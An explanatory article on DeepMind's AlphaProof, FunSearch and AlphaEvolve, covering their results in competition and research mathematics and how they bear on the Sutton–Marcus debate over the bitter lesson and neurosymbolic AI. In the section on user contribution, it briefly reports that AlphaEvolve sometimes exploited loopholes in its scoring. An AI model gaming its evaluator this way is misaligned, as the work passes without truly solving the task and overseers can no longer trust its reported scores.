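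Test-time training added roughly 15 more, but it used between 100 and 1,000 times the computation of the 12-hour search. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary tree search with 50 or 500 TPU-days per problem, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning on variants rather than the additional computation. Learning probably made a real difference, given how slowly the tree search improved with more time.

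The effect of learning is clearer in the main training stage. By the end of that stage, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of the historical IMO problems with only 300 simulations. Earlier versions of the network could not solve as many even with vastly more search.

With the largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of the number theory problems in formal-imo and 72.6% of the algebra, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics. The translator was also weakest on combinatorics, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good problems to practise on, though combinatorics may simply be harder for this kind of search. Test-time training didn't help on the 20 geometry problems in the Putnam set, where the solve rate was 39.5% after the 12-hour search and 35.0% with 500 TPU-days of training.

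Hubert and colleagues removed from the training data both Lean proofs of the test problems and problems closely resembling those in the test. They acknowledge that the network's general training text might still have included ordinary-language solutions to some of the older problems, a difficulty that a new competition avoids.

### The 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad

The IMO is an annual competition for school students, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. Before the 2024 problems came out, DeepMind stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. For the geometry problem, DeepMind used a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, because Mathlib lacked many of the necessary concepts.

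| Problem | Subject | System | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 7 | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 7 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | 0 | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 7 | 2–3 days |

Fields medalist Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired that year's problem selection committee, graded the solutions under the official rules. The solutions earned 28 points in total, the top of the silver-medal range. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), 58 of the 609 contestants reached the gold threshold of 29. Only five contestants solved Problem 6, the hardest.

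Four of the problems asked contestants to find an answer as well as prove it. For each, Gemini generated 500 candidate answers, and AlphaProof tried to refute every candidate for up to ten minutes. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6. The Olympiad result therefore depended on a general language model for the answers and on Lean for the proofs.

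The comparison with a silver medallist needs qualification. Krywko (2025), in *DeepMind's latest*, points out that AlphaProof's own 21 points would have earned a bronze, and that it would have exceeded the students' time limit. The human translations probably mattered less. The judges had told DeepMind that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal problems, and in a side experiment the automatic translator handled all three problems that AlphaProof solved. However, Problem 5 was so hard to express in Lean that the experts had not managed it by the end of the first day.

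### Limitations and outside use

Hubert and colleagues say that training on this scale is probably out of reach for most academic groups, and that AlphaProof needs a faster way to solve hard problems than several days of test-time training. They also note that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts. AlphaProof does not invent new concepts or judge which questions are interesting, as mathematicians often must in research.

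Researchers have since applied other Lean provers to problems outside competitions. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, which also uses MCTS, and AxiomProver have each produced Lean proofs for open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

Gowers said in DeepMind's announcement that AlphaProof's ability to find a non-obvious construction was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. When the full paper came out in November 2025, Hubert told Krywko that DeepMind would offer a version of the tool to a few trusted testers to see whether mathematicians found it useful.

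Other mathematicians could still examine the published proofs, though this was not always easy. In *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a forum thread started by Wieser (2025), one of AlphaProof's developers, Timothy Chow reported that he had copied one of the Putnam proofs into Lean and got an error. Another member explained that a tactic in the proof had changed since AlphaProof found it, and Wieser told Chow where to find the right version of Lean. The proofs are also hard to read, since the reward favours short proofs regardless of clarity. DeepMind had added explanatory comments to its Olympiad proofs in 2024, but Wieser said the journal version left them out to save space.

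## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve improve imperfect attempts a little at a time, so they need an evaluator that scores each attempt. If the task is to satisfy as many conditions as possible from a long list, the number satisfied is a natural score. Lean's kernel, however, only accepts or rejects a proof. Romera-Paredes and colleagues place theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it is unclear how to score partial progress on a proof.

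### The shared loop

The user supplies a starting program, which has to run but can perform very poorly. In AlphaEvolve, it may consist of functions that always return the same number. In each round, the LLM changes some of the better programs in the pool, the evaluator scores the results, and the system keeps the good ones. FunSearch discards programs that crash, exceed a time or memory limit, or return an invalid answer.

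The LLM's weights normally stay fixed, so later proposals improve because the prompts contain better examples.

Genetic programming used the same loop long before LLMs, but people had to design the rules for changing a program, and most random changes to code are useless. An LLM is trained on a vast amount of human code, so its changes are usually valid and sometimes interesting. Romera-Paredes and colleagues see Codey, the model in FunSearch, mainly as a source of varied programs with occasional good ideas, and they doubt that it uses much context about the problem.

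Searching for programs also makes very large answers manageable. One of the mathematical objects FunSearch found contains more than 200,000 vectors, but the program that generates it is a few lines long.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

In the cap set problem, each point is a list of n numbers, each of them 0, 1 or 2. The aim is to collect as many points as possible with no three on a line. Three points are on a line if, in every position, their numbers are all the same or all different. When n is 2, the points form a 3×3 grid, and lines can wrap around its edges. For example, (0,2), (1,0) and (2,1) are on a line. The largest such set on this grid has four points.

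Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that there are around 3^1600 possibilities to search.

The researchers wrote most of the program themselves. Their fixed code, called a skeleton, starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch evolves only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gives every point the same one. The set is always valid because the skeleton never completes a line, but a bad priority function makes it small.

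Each prompt contains two earlier versions of the function, `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the lower-scoring one first. The prompt ends with only the first line of `priority_v2`, and Codey writes the rest. Two examples worked better than one, but more than two made little further difference.

FunSearch divides its pool into separate populations, called islands, which all start with the same program. Programs from different islands never appear in the same prompt. Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program, deletes all the programs on the worse half, and restarts each of those islands with the best program from a surviving one. If small changes can't improve the scores on an island, this reset frees its computing time for a more promising program. Within an island, FunSearch favours programs with high scores and, among programs with identical scores, shorter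 ones.

A typical experiment used 15 processes to run the language model and 150 to evaluate programs, and the published results took on the order of a million samples from the model. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 runs found it.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues also used FunSearch to improve an estimate of how fast the largest cap sets grow with dimension. If the largest cap set in n dimensions has c points, the nth root of c approaches a constant, called the capacity, as n increases. FunSearch raised the best lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and saw that it treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. When they restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, FunSearch reached 2.2202. Most of the gain came after people had read the code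 and changed the search. The capacity could still be as high as 2.756, the best upper bound.

FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when each item must be placed as soon as it arrives. A common rule, best fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. On simulated sequences of 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. The evolved rule uses a nearly full bin only if the item fits very tightly, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will ever fill. The advantage was smaller on the smallest set of standard test problems, where the excess fell from 5.81% to 5.30%.

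### How AlphaEvolve changes whole programs

AlphaEvolve's users mark the parts of a program that the system may change, which can be in different places in the code. The LLM returns a list of edits, each consisting of a passage of the existing code and its replacement. A single proposal can therefore change several functions that have to work together, which FunSearch can't do. The prompts also contain more information than FunSearch's, such as equations, research papers, and the output and scores of earlier programs.

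The version of AlphaEvolve in Google DeepMind's 2025 white paper uses the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate most of the suggestions and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to contribute occasional better ones. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that included a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model added variety.

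AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its models, where FunSearch needed millions, so it can use far more computing time to test each program. DeepMind considers about 100 hours of computing per program feasible. To save time, the evaluator can start with small, easy tests and move to harder ones only if the program does well. Users can also have programs scored on several measures. DeepMind found that this often improves the result even if only one measure matters, possibly because programs that do well on different measures give the LLM more varied examples.

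The pool combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs into cells by chosen features and keeps the best program in each cell, even if programs in other cells score higher. This description comes from *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open-source system of the same kind. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of features.

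### One problem over three generations

Suppose we have 50 points and want to join as many pairs as possible with lines, without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. Georgiev and colleagues use this problem to explain AlphaEvolve. The run below is invented, as are the scores marked with an asterisk, but the other scores are correct counts of the lines. The evaluator gives zero to any drawing that breaks a rule. The pool has two cells, one for programs that use random choices and one for programs that follow a fixed pattern.

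| Generation | Program | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Join all the points in one ring | 50 | First fixed-pattern program |
| 1 | Also join each point to the one seven places further on | 0 | Discarded, because it creates loops of four |
| 1 | Try pairs in random order and join them if the rules allow | 118* | First random program |
| 2 | Do the same, but start with the points that have fewest lines | 126* | Replaces the earlier random program |
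| 2 | Make ten rings of five and link the rings in pairs | 75 | Replaces the single ring |
| 3 | Link every ring in one half to every ring in the other half, using a rule from modular arithmetic | 175 | Best program overall |

A pool that kept only the highest-scoring program would have dropped the program with 75 lines, from which the last program descends. The final drawing is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, which has 175 lines, the maximum possible. The evaluator cannot detect that this is the maximum, so the run would continue until somebody stopped it. A real run would probably need many more generations to make the last step.

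### Matrices, data centres and chips

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers, with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method uses 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 matrices, so his method can be applied at both levels, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve's method works for complex numbers and therefore also for ordinary ones.

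AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searched numerically for multiplication methods. The starting version used standard gradient descent. Over 15 changes, AlphaEvolve altered the program's loss function, its random starting values and the way it updated its numbers. The evaluator rounded the results to whole or half numbers so that the final method would be exact.

DeepMind describes this as the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. The claim is limited to this setting because methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed. Those methods can't multiply larger matrices by treating blocks as single numbers. An earlier DeepMind system had also reached 47 for arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. AlphaEvolve improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes, but only matched it for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices, at 23 and 93 multiplications.

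Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while its processors are still partly idle, which wastes the spare capacity. AlphaEvolve used a simulator built on records of past workloads to evolve a short formula for choosing which machine should take each job. After Google introduced the formula across its data centres, it measured an average saving of 0.7% of its total computing resources compared with the previous formula. The formula only ranks machines that can run the job, so a bad ranking could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine that is too small.

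In another project, AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a low-level program that performs one operation on a chip, by finding a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into pieces. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the rule experts had designed, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a TPU, although Google's standard design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage.

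Anyone can check the matrix results by doing the algebra. The figures for data centres and kernels come from Google's measurements of its own systems, and outsiders can't easily repeat them.

### The study of 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from the mathematical literature. They report that it rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and found better ones in several. DeepMind's white paper reports that, on an earlier set of more than 50 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75% and improved it on about 20%. Neither set is a random sample of mathematical problems. Tao and Gómez-Serrano suggested most of the problems on which the white paper reports improvements, and advised on how to express them for AlphaEvolve.

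The problems in this table are part of the larger study:

| Problem | Better | Earlier best | AlphaEvolve | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | Improved |
| First autocorrelation constant | Lower | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | Improved |
| Second autocorrelation constant | Higher | 0.88922 | 0.961 | Improved |
| Erdős's minimum overlap constant | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | Improved |
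| Difference bases | Lower | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Improved, with expert code |
| Energy of 306 electrons on a sphere | Lower | 43,862.5698 | 43,862.5698 | Matched |
| Smallest gap between 200 points on a sphere | Higher | 0.26099 | 0.26082 | Fell short |
| Uncertainty principle constant | Lower | 0.3102 | 0.3216 | Fell short |

These improvements vary greatly in size, and some records didn't last. AlphaEvolve first raised the lower bound on the second autocorrelation constant to 0.8962. Boyer and Li independently reached 0.9016 with gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues then ran AlphaEvolve for longer, and it reached 0.961 after it also began using gradients. Damek Davis later tried several other optimisation methods on the first autocorrelation constant and could not beat AlphaEvolve. Johann Schellhorn refined AlphaEvolve's new packings of 11 and 12 hexagons and was surprised to find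 that they were not completely symmetric.

Matching a known result is weaker evidence of discovery, because the answer may be in the LLM's training data. On one classical inequality, AlphaEvolve proposed the correct function within two iterations. Georgiev and colleagues attribute this to the model recognising the problem.

For most problems, AlphaEvolve was used in search mode, in which the programs it evolves are themselves search procedures. Each program starts from the best object found so far and tries to improve it. A call to an LLM is slow and expensive, but one of these programs can test millions of candidates with little computation, so search mode tests far more candidates per call. The successful programs often change during a run, from broad searches early on to fine adjustments near the end. They are hard to interpret, though, and the final object may be irregular.

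In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size of a problem. It found a new construction this way for the finite-field Kakeya problem, where the goal is to find the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. Deep Think, another AI system, produced a proof for the three-dimensional case, and AlphaProof formalized it in Lean. People had to check the proofs in four and five dimensions by hand.

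AlphaEvolve finds examples, so it can't show that no better example exists. In 11 dimensions, the number of spheres could still be as high as 868. AlphaEvolve also found no counterexamples to several well-known conjectures, which leaves them open. Its examples can still correct a mistaken belief. Its examples for one problem about polynomials showed that Georgiev and colleagues had overlooked a consequence of their own assumptions. The researchers then conjectured two new inequalities, which Tang later proved.

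### How much the user contributes

AlphaEvolve didn't beat the earlier record on difference bases until Georgiev and colleagues gave it code for a known construction. On another problem, it did much better once they told it in the prompt that a better answer was possible. They say that experts in a problem always got better results than other users. They also had to design evaluators carefully, because AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in the scoring.

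They needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the scores. This may be because a well-known mathematical problem already has a clear measure of success, while a new scientific problem often doesn't.

Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* recommends the system mainly for optimisation problems that are hard to solve exactly, and instructs users to start with code that works but performs poorly. For example, the 2026 study of homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with data while it remains encrypted, uses AlphaEvolve to optimise such computations on TPUs.

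### Successors, and systems that also train the model

DeepMind has not released AlphaEvolve's code, so other groups have built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. Assumpção and colleagues report that CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problem instances. With a much smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, it beat AlphaEvolve on two problems about packing circles into a square, at roughly a tenth of the cost of using leading closed models. It did substantially worse on the autocorrelation problems. These comparisons use AlphaEvolve's reported scores because nobody outside Google could run both systems under the same conditions. In a direct test against OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve with equal budgets, CodeEvolve found the best solution on six of the nine instances.

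Some successors also change the language model during the search. ThetaEvolve trains an open model with reinforcement learning, and Surina and colleagues fine-tune their model while the evolutionary loop runs. This training makes the model more likely to produce programs like those that scored well, so the search improves the model as well as the pool of programs. AlphaProof's test-time training does something similar for proofs.

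According to Assumpção and colleagues, ThetaEvolve has produced record solutions to some problems from AlphaEvolve's white paper, and it did much better than CodeEvolve on autocorrelation. But it needs large-scale infrastructure for reinforcement learning, whereas a system with a frozen model only needs access to the model's output. DeepMind said in 2025 that it was still unclear how much continuous training would help at AlphaEvolve's scale.

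## Do these systems support the bitter lesson or the case for neurosymbolic AI?

Richard Sutton and Gary Marcus draw opposite conclusions from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, once taught David Silver, the lead author of DeepMind's Go papers. He said in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the programs' success made him "feel vindicated". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent advocate of neurosymbolic AI, has said that the same programs are close to the design he was already recommending.

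The disagreement between Sutton and Marcus combines three questions: whether tree search is symbolic, whether it counts as knowledge of a domain such as Go, and whether added structure helps or hinders as computation grows. They can both be right about the first because they use different categories. Only the third requires a prediction.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. His explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan their projects as if the amount available were fixed. If it were fixed, adding human knowledge about the problem would be one of the few ways to improve a program. Adding this knowledge helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying, but the program later stops improving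 and somebody else makes the breakthrough by scaling up computation.

Sutton names two methods that seem to scale without limit, search and learning. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. In Go, researchers worked hard to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game, but Sutton says this work proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. He also credits self-play, which let Go programs learn a value function. His other examples are speech recognition and computer vision.

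On this reading, tree search is a general method. Sutton objects to building people's discoveries into a program, including simple theories of space, objects or symmetries. He wants engineers to build in only methods that let the program make its own discoveries. Monte Carlo tree search is such a method because it finds good moves, whereas a rule about good opening moves in Go is a discovery people have already made.

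Summaries of the essay often miss this point. Scientific American describes the chess example as a victory for programs that were "fed lots of game data", but Sutton credits search. The article then gives Stockfish's tree of moves as an example of the symbolic methods that Sutton's critics think he undervalues, even though Sutton was praising chess programs that search huge trees.

### Marcus on AlphaZero

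Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, asks how much of an intelligent system has to be present before it learns anything. He writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate ways of representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and only a minimal *a*, such as a rule for adjusting weights.

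DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus replies that its programmers supplied the rules, the structure of the board, a procedure for exploiting Go's symmetries and, above all, the tree search. They also chose convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detector at every point on the board, so the network can recognise a pattern in one corner after learning it in another. He calls the result "a deeply structured hybrid" of deep learning and traditional symbolic techniques.

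To show that this structure mattered, Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero with an agent that DeepMind had built in 2015 to play Atari video games. The Atari agent was closer to a blank slate in four ways:

- Its programmers gave it no game rules.
- It received only the screen's pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves.
- It had no procedure for multiplying its training data with facts about a particular game.
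- It had no tree search.

Marcus thinks it plausible that the Atari agent could not have reached the highest level at Go without changes. If so, he infers, the Go programs are better partly because of their additional structure.

The inference is reasonable but weak. Marcus suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari agent on Go and not reported its failure, but he offered no evidence. Even if the agent had failed, that would not have shown which of its many differences from AlphaGo was responsible. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of each game and played both Atari and board games. This weakens the case for built-in rules but not for built-in tree search.

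Marcus considers it indisputable that DeepMind removed less human knowledge from its systems than it claimed, and that they would probably do worse without the rest. He is less confident that adding the right structure would help with AI in general, because when he wrote, nobody had systematically tested which kinds help across many tasks.

AlphaZero supports the general idea of building in useful structure better than it supports Marcus's theory of what that structure should be. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, Marcus listed ten things that AI might need from the start, including representations of objects, operations over variables, and causality. LeCun answered that none of them had to be innate. Convolution gives AlphaZero one item on the list, translational invariance, and its board encoding supplies a limited way of representing locations. Tree search isn't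 on the list, and Marcus says people probably learn it.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

The case for neurosymbolic AI is stronger in geometry. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic deduction engine, a program that derives new facts from axioms. Ernest Davis and Marcus explain in *AlphaGeometry2* that researchers have been building such engines since the late 1950s. The engines had trouble with proofs that require adding a point, line or circle not given in the problem. DeepMind trained the language model on a huge set of automatically generated proofs to suggest these additions, and the engine works out what follows from each one.

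AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Davis and Marcus emphasise how much of it people wrote by hand, including an elaborate algorithm for drawing a diagram that satisfies the problem's conditions. They also say that, unlike AlphaZero, it is far from being a single general-purpose learning system. Its formal language could not express six of the 50 problems, or many simple questions that a good high-school student could answer. In a test, automatic translation into this language succeeded for only 30 of the 50 problems, so a fully automatic version could have solved at most 60%.

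Google DeepMind introduced AlphaProof as "reinforcement-learning based", but *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024) quotes its description of AlphaGeometry as "a neuro-symbolic system". Marcus considers both systems neurosymbolic, since AlphaProof's language model feeds a search through formal proofs that Lean checks. But he calls the human translation of the problems "a kind of cheat".

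Marcus also presents the two systems as a reply to LeCun, who had argued that logical reasoning is incompatible with gradient-based learning because logic is discrete. Gradient descent works through small changes, whereas a step in a proof is either valid or invalid. AlphaProof avoids this problem because no gradient has to pass through Lean; the network only learns to imitate the tactics in completed proofs. LeCun's objection may still apply to attempts to put logic inside a network, but it does not rule out systems in which a network and a logical program exchange results.

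### Is tree search symbolic?

AlphaZero's tree search is symbolic in the ordinary sense of the word. Each node in the tree stands for a definite position, each branch for a legal move, and a program handles them by explicit rules.

In a 2020 lecture, the computer scientist Henry Kautz classified neurosymbolic systems by how their parts fit together:

| Arrangement | Example |
|---|---|
| A network takes in symbols and produces symbols | A language model |
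| A symbolic program calls a network | AlphaGo |
| A network turns raw input into symbols for a reasoning program | A system that identifies objects in a picture and then answers logical questions about them |
| A symbolic program produces training data for a network | A network that learns algebra from problems a computer algebra system has solved |
| Symbolic rules determine a network's structure | A network built from logical formulas |
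| A network calls a symbolic program while it works | A chatbot that uses a calculator |

Kautz uses AlphaGo as his example of a symbolic program that calls a network, and AlphaProof is built the same way. AlphaZero arguably also belongs in a second category, because its search produces the training data for its network.

Kautz's scheme is broad enough to include an ordinary language model. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, does not count a language model as neurosymbolic merely because its inputs and outputs are symbols, or a network merely because it is written in a programming language such as Python. He distinguishes hybrid systems, in which a symbolic program and a network communicate, from integrated ones, in which researchers translate symbolic knowledge into a network and extract it again after training. AlphaZero and AlphaProof are hybrids. Nobody extracts logical rules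 from their networks, so their success is little evidence for the integrated approach, which d'Avila Garcez wants to scale up.

Researchers also disagree over whether a system that learns to manipulate symbols for itself is still a hybrid. In 2022, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that "symbolic manipulation is a necessary feature for creating human-like AI", but argued that a system could learn it. Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, quotes this as a major concession. He replies that what makes a system a hybrid is the mechanisms it uses, however it acquired them. Browning and LeCun associate hybrids more narrowly with a fixed symbolic module that gradient descent can't adjust. AlphaZero meets both definitions, because its engineers wrote the search and training never changes it.

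None of this contradicts Sutton's essay. He contrasts general methods with human knowledge, whereas Marcus contrasts symbols with neural networks, so tree search can be both general and symbolic. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles to test AI on unfamiliar tasks, combines the two ideas in his proposals for program search, in which a neural network suggests which programs to try and the answer is an explicit program. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work in a similar way.

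### Is tree search knowledge of the domain?

Engineers can test whether a search relies on knowledge of one problem by moving it to another and seeing what they have to change. AlphaZero uses the same search for chess, shogi and Go, so that search cannot contain much knowledge specific to Go. The symmetry procedure does rely on such knowledge, since DeepMind had to drop it for chess.

However, the search contains assumptions about the kind of problem. It works best when the choices are distinct, their consequences are predictable and the program can try many lines of play before choosing a move. Marcus points out that a leading poker program needed different structures, and that most of the Atari games DeepMind used required only short-term tactics, so tree search would have added little. AlphaProof needed a new kind of node for proof steps that leave several goals to prove, and AlphaEvolve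 doesn't use a tree search at all.

MCTS is more general than AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, which works only in geometry, but less general than gradient descent. Sutton is right that it is not human knowledge of Go in the sense his essay criticises, though its success in board games doesn't make it suitable for every task, as Marcus points out. Marcus concludes only that AlphaZero's mechanisms may suffice for two-player games with no chance, no hidden information and a clear winner and loser.

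The rules of the game are harder to classify. Marcus counts them as innate structure because they are specific to one game. But they are not advice about how to play well, the sort of knowledge Sutton says holds programs back. Sutton's essay does not mention the rules of the game.

### Does added structure help or hinder as computation grows?

Between AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind removed one human contribution after another, and the programs became stronger. This appears to confirm the bitter lesson. The table describes the main components in the two writers' terms.

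| Component | Marcus's terms | Sutton's terms | In AlphaZero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | Experience | Human knowledge | No |
| Hand-made features | Innate representation | Human knowledge | No |
| Board symmetries | Innate algorithm and knowledge | Human knowledge | No |
| Convolution | Innate structure | A general notion that modern networks use | Yes |
| Game rules | Innate representation | Not discussed | Yes |
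| Tree search | Innate algorithm and representation | General method | Yes |

The human games, the most famous thing DeepMind removed, count as experience in Marcus's formula. A network that learns from expert games starts out no less blank than one that learns from self-play. AlphaGo Zero's victory over its predecessors therefore shows that human examples were unnecessary, which is Sutton's point, but it is little evidence for or against innate structure.

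The hand-made features and the symmetries are a fairer test, because both writers would count them as built-in knowledge. AlphaZero did without them, as Sutton would expect. But it also trained on far more games than the version of AlphaGo Zero it beat, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing that knowledge. Still, if more computation can make up for missing knowledge, that is close to what the bitter lesson predicts.

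The sequence cannot settle the argument over tree search, because DeepMind never removed it from these programs. Marcus can attribute the result to discarding unhelpful structure and keeping the helpful part, while Sutton can attribute it to discarding knowledge and keeping search and learning.

DeepMind's later systems make the question harder to answer because they use human knowledge again. AlphaProof learns from human text and proofs before it practises by itself, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve depend on language models trained on human writing. If the bitter lesson holds here too, systems that start with much less human material should eventually overtake them. AlphaZero did this in board games, but no comparable system has yet done it in mathematics.

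In 2025, language models appeared to overtake the more specialised systems at the IMO. Google DeepMind's Deep Think, an advanced version of Gemini, and an unnamed OpenAI model each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Davis and Marcus report in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that Deep Think worked under the same conditions as the students. A year earlier, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had needed humans to translate the problems, and AlphaProof had taken days. Deep Think also solved the 2025 geometry problem with the kind of proof its setters probably had in mind. This result counts against Marcus's claim, in his 2024 essay on AlphaProof, that the approach behind generative AI had reached a plateau.

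The 2025 result is weaker evidence about structure, because neither company explained how its system worked. OpenAI described its system as a language model that predicts the next token, but Davis and Marcus doubted that it was a standard one because its proofs were written in an odd style. DeepMind said it gave Deep Think a collection of high-quality solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. Both are human knowledge of the domain, even though nobody coded them into a deduction engine. The result suggests that a hand-built geometry engine was not worth keeping for long, but it does not show that search or human examples were unnecessary.

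Experiments with small amounts of data favour built-in structure. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who combines neural networks with symbolic programs, told Nature about one in which a system answers questions about the positions of objects in a picture. She said a pure neural network would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, whereas her system needs a tenth as many. With 1% of the examples, her system still reaches 92%. But Sutton also expects built-in knowledge to help in the short term, so the result fits his view as well as Marcus's. To decide between them, we would need to know whether the advantage lasts when data and computation are plentiful.

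In *A Better Lesson*, his March 2019 reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a fair comparison should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity. He pointed out that people designed convolution so that a network could recognise an object anywhere in a picture. A network could perhaps learn to do this by itself, but it would need far more computation, and Brooks doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Sutton's essay is vulnerable on this point because he advises against building in symmetries, but his own example of success in computer vision uses convolution, which builds one in.

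### What Sutton and Marcus say now

Sutton does not share the optimism of the many supporters of larger language models who cite his essay. According to The Tech (2026), he calls these models a "dead end" for superintelligence and wants agents that keep learning while people use them. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models use massive computation and also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects them to reach the limits of the available text and lose to systems that learn from experience, which would make them another case of the bitter lesson.

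Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton answered that nothing prevents it in principle, but that in practice starting with human knowledge "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because people get locked into it. AlphaProof is a partial counterexample, since it starts with human text and proofs and then improves through reinforcement learning. Sutton might not accept this example, since he told Patel that mathematics differs from the physical world: its consequences can be computed, whereas an agent has to learn how the physical world behaves.

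Sutton made a similar distinction about simulators in 2026, after he and Khurram Javed had founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. He told Sequoia Capital that any simulation of the real world is tiny compared with the world itself. Javed added that agents should plan with simulators they have learned and can correct, because a simulator written by people improves only when people notice its mistakes. AlphaZero's simulator needs no correction because the rules of Go are complete. So Sutton welcomes AlphaZero's success but does not expect its hand-written simulator to be a suitable basis for a general agent.

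Sutton still supports planning. The abstract of his 2025 talk *The Oak Architecture* includes world models and planning, with every component learning continually. The Decoder reports that he wants the agent to start with no specific knowledge. He also told Sequoia Capital that AI needs "fancy algorithms" that scale with computation. But he rejects hand-made content, and he told Nature, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted" element to today's AI is probably a mistake.

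In *Game over for pure LLMs* (September 2025), Marcus welcomed Sutton's criticism of language models. He still considers the bitter lesson overstated, and summarises it as the claim that progress has always come from scaling and never from hand engineering. Sutton's essay makes a weaker claim, since it says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. By Marcus's account, both want world models, but Sutton relies more on reinforcement learning, while Marcus prefers neurosymbolic methods and innate constraints. "Quite likely we need some of both," he adds.

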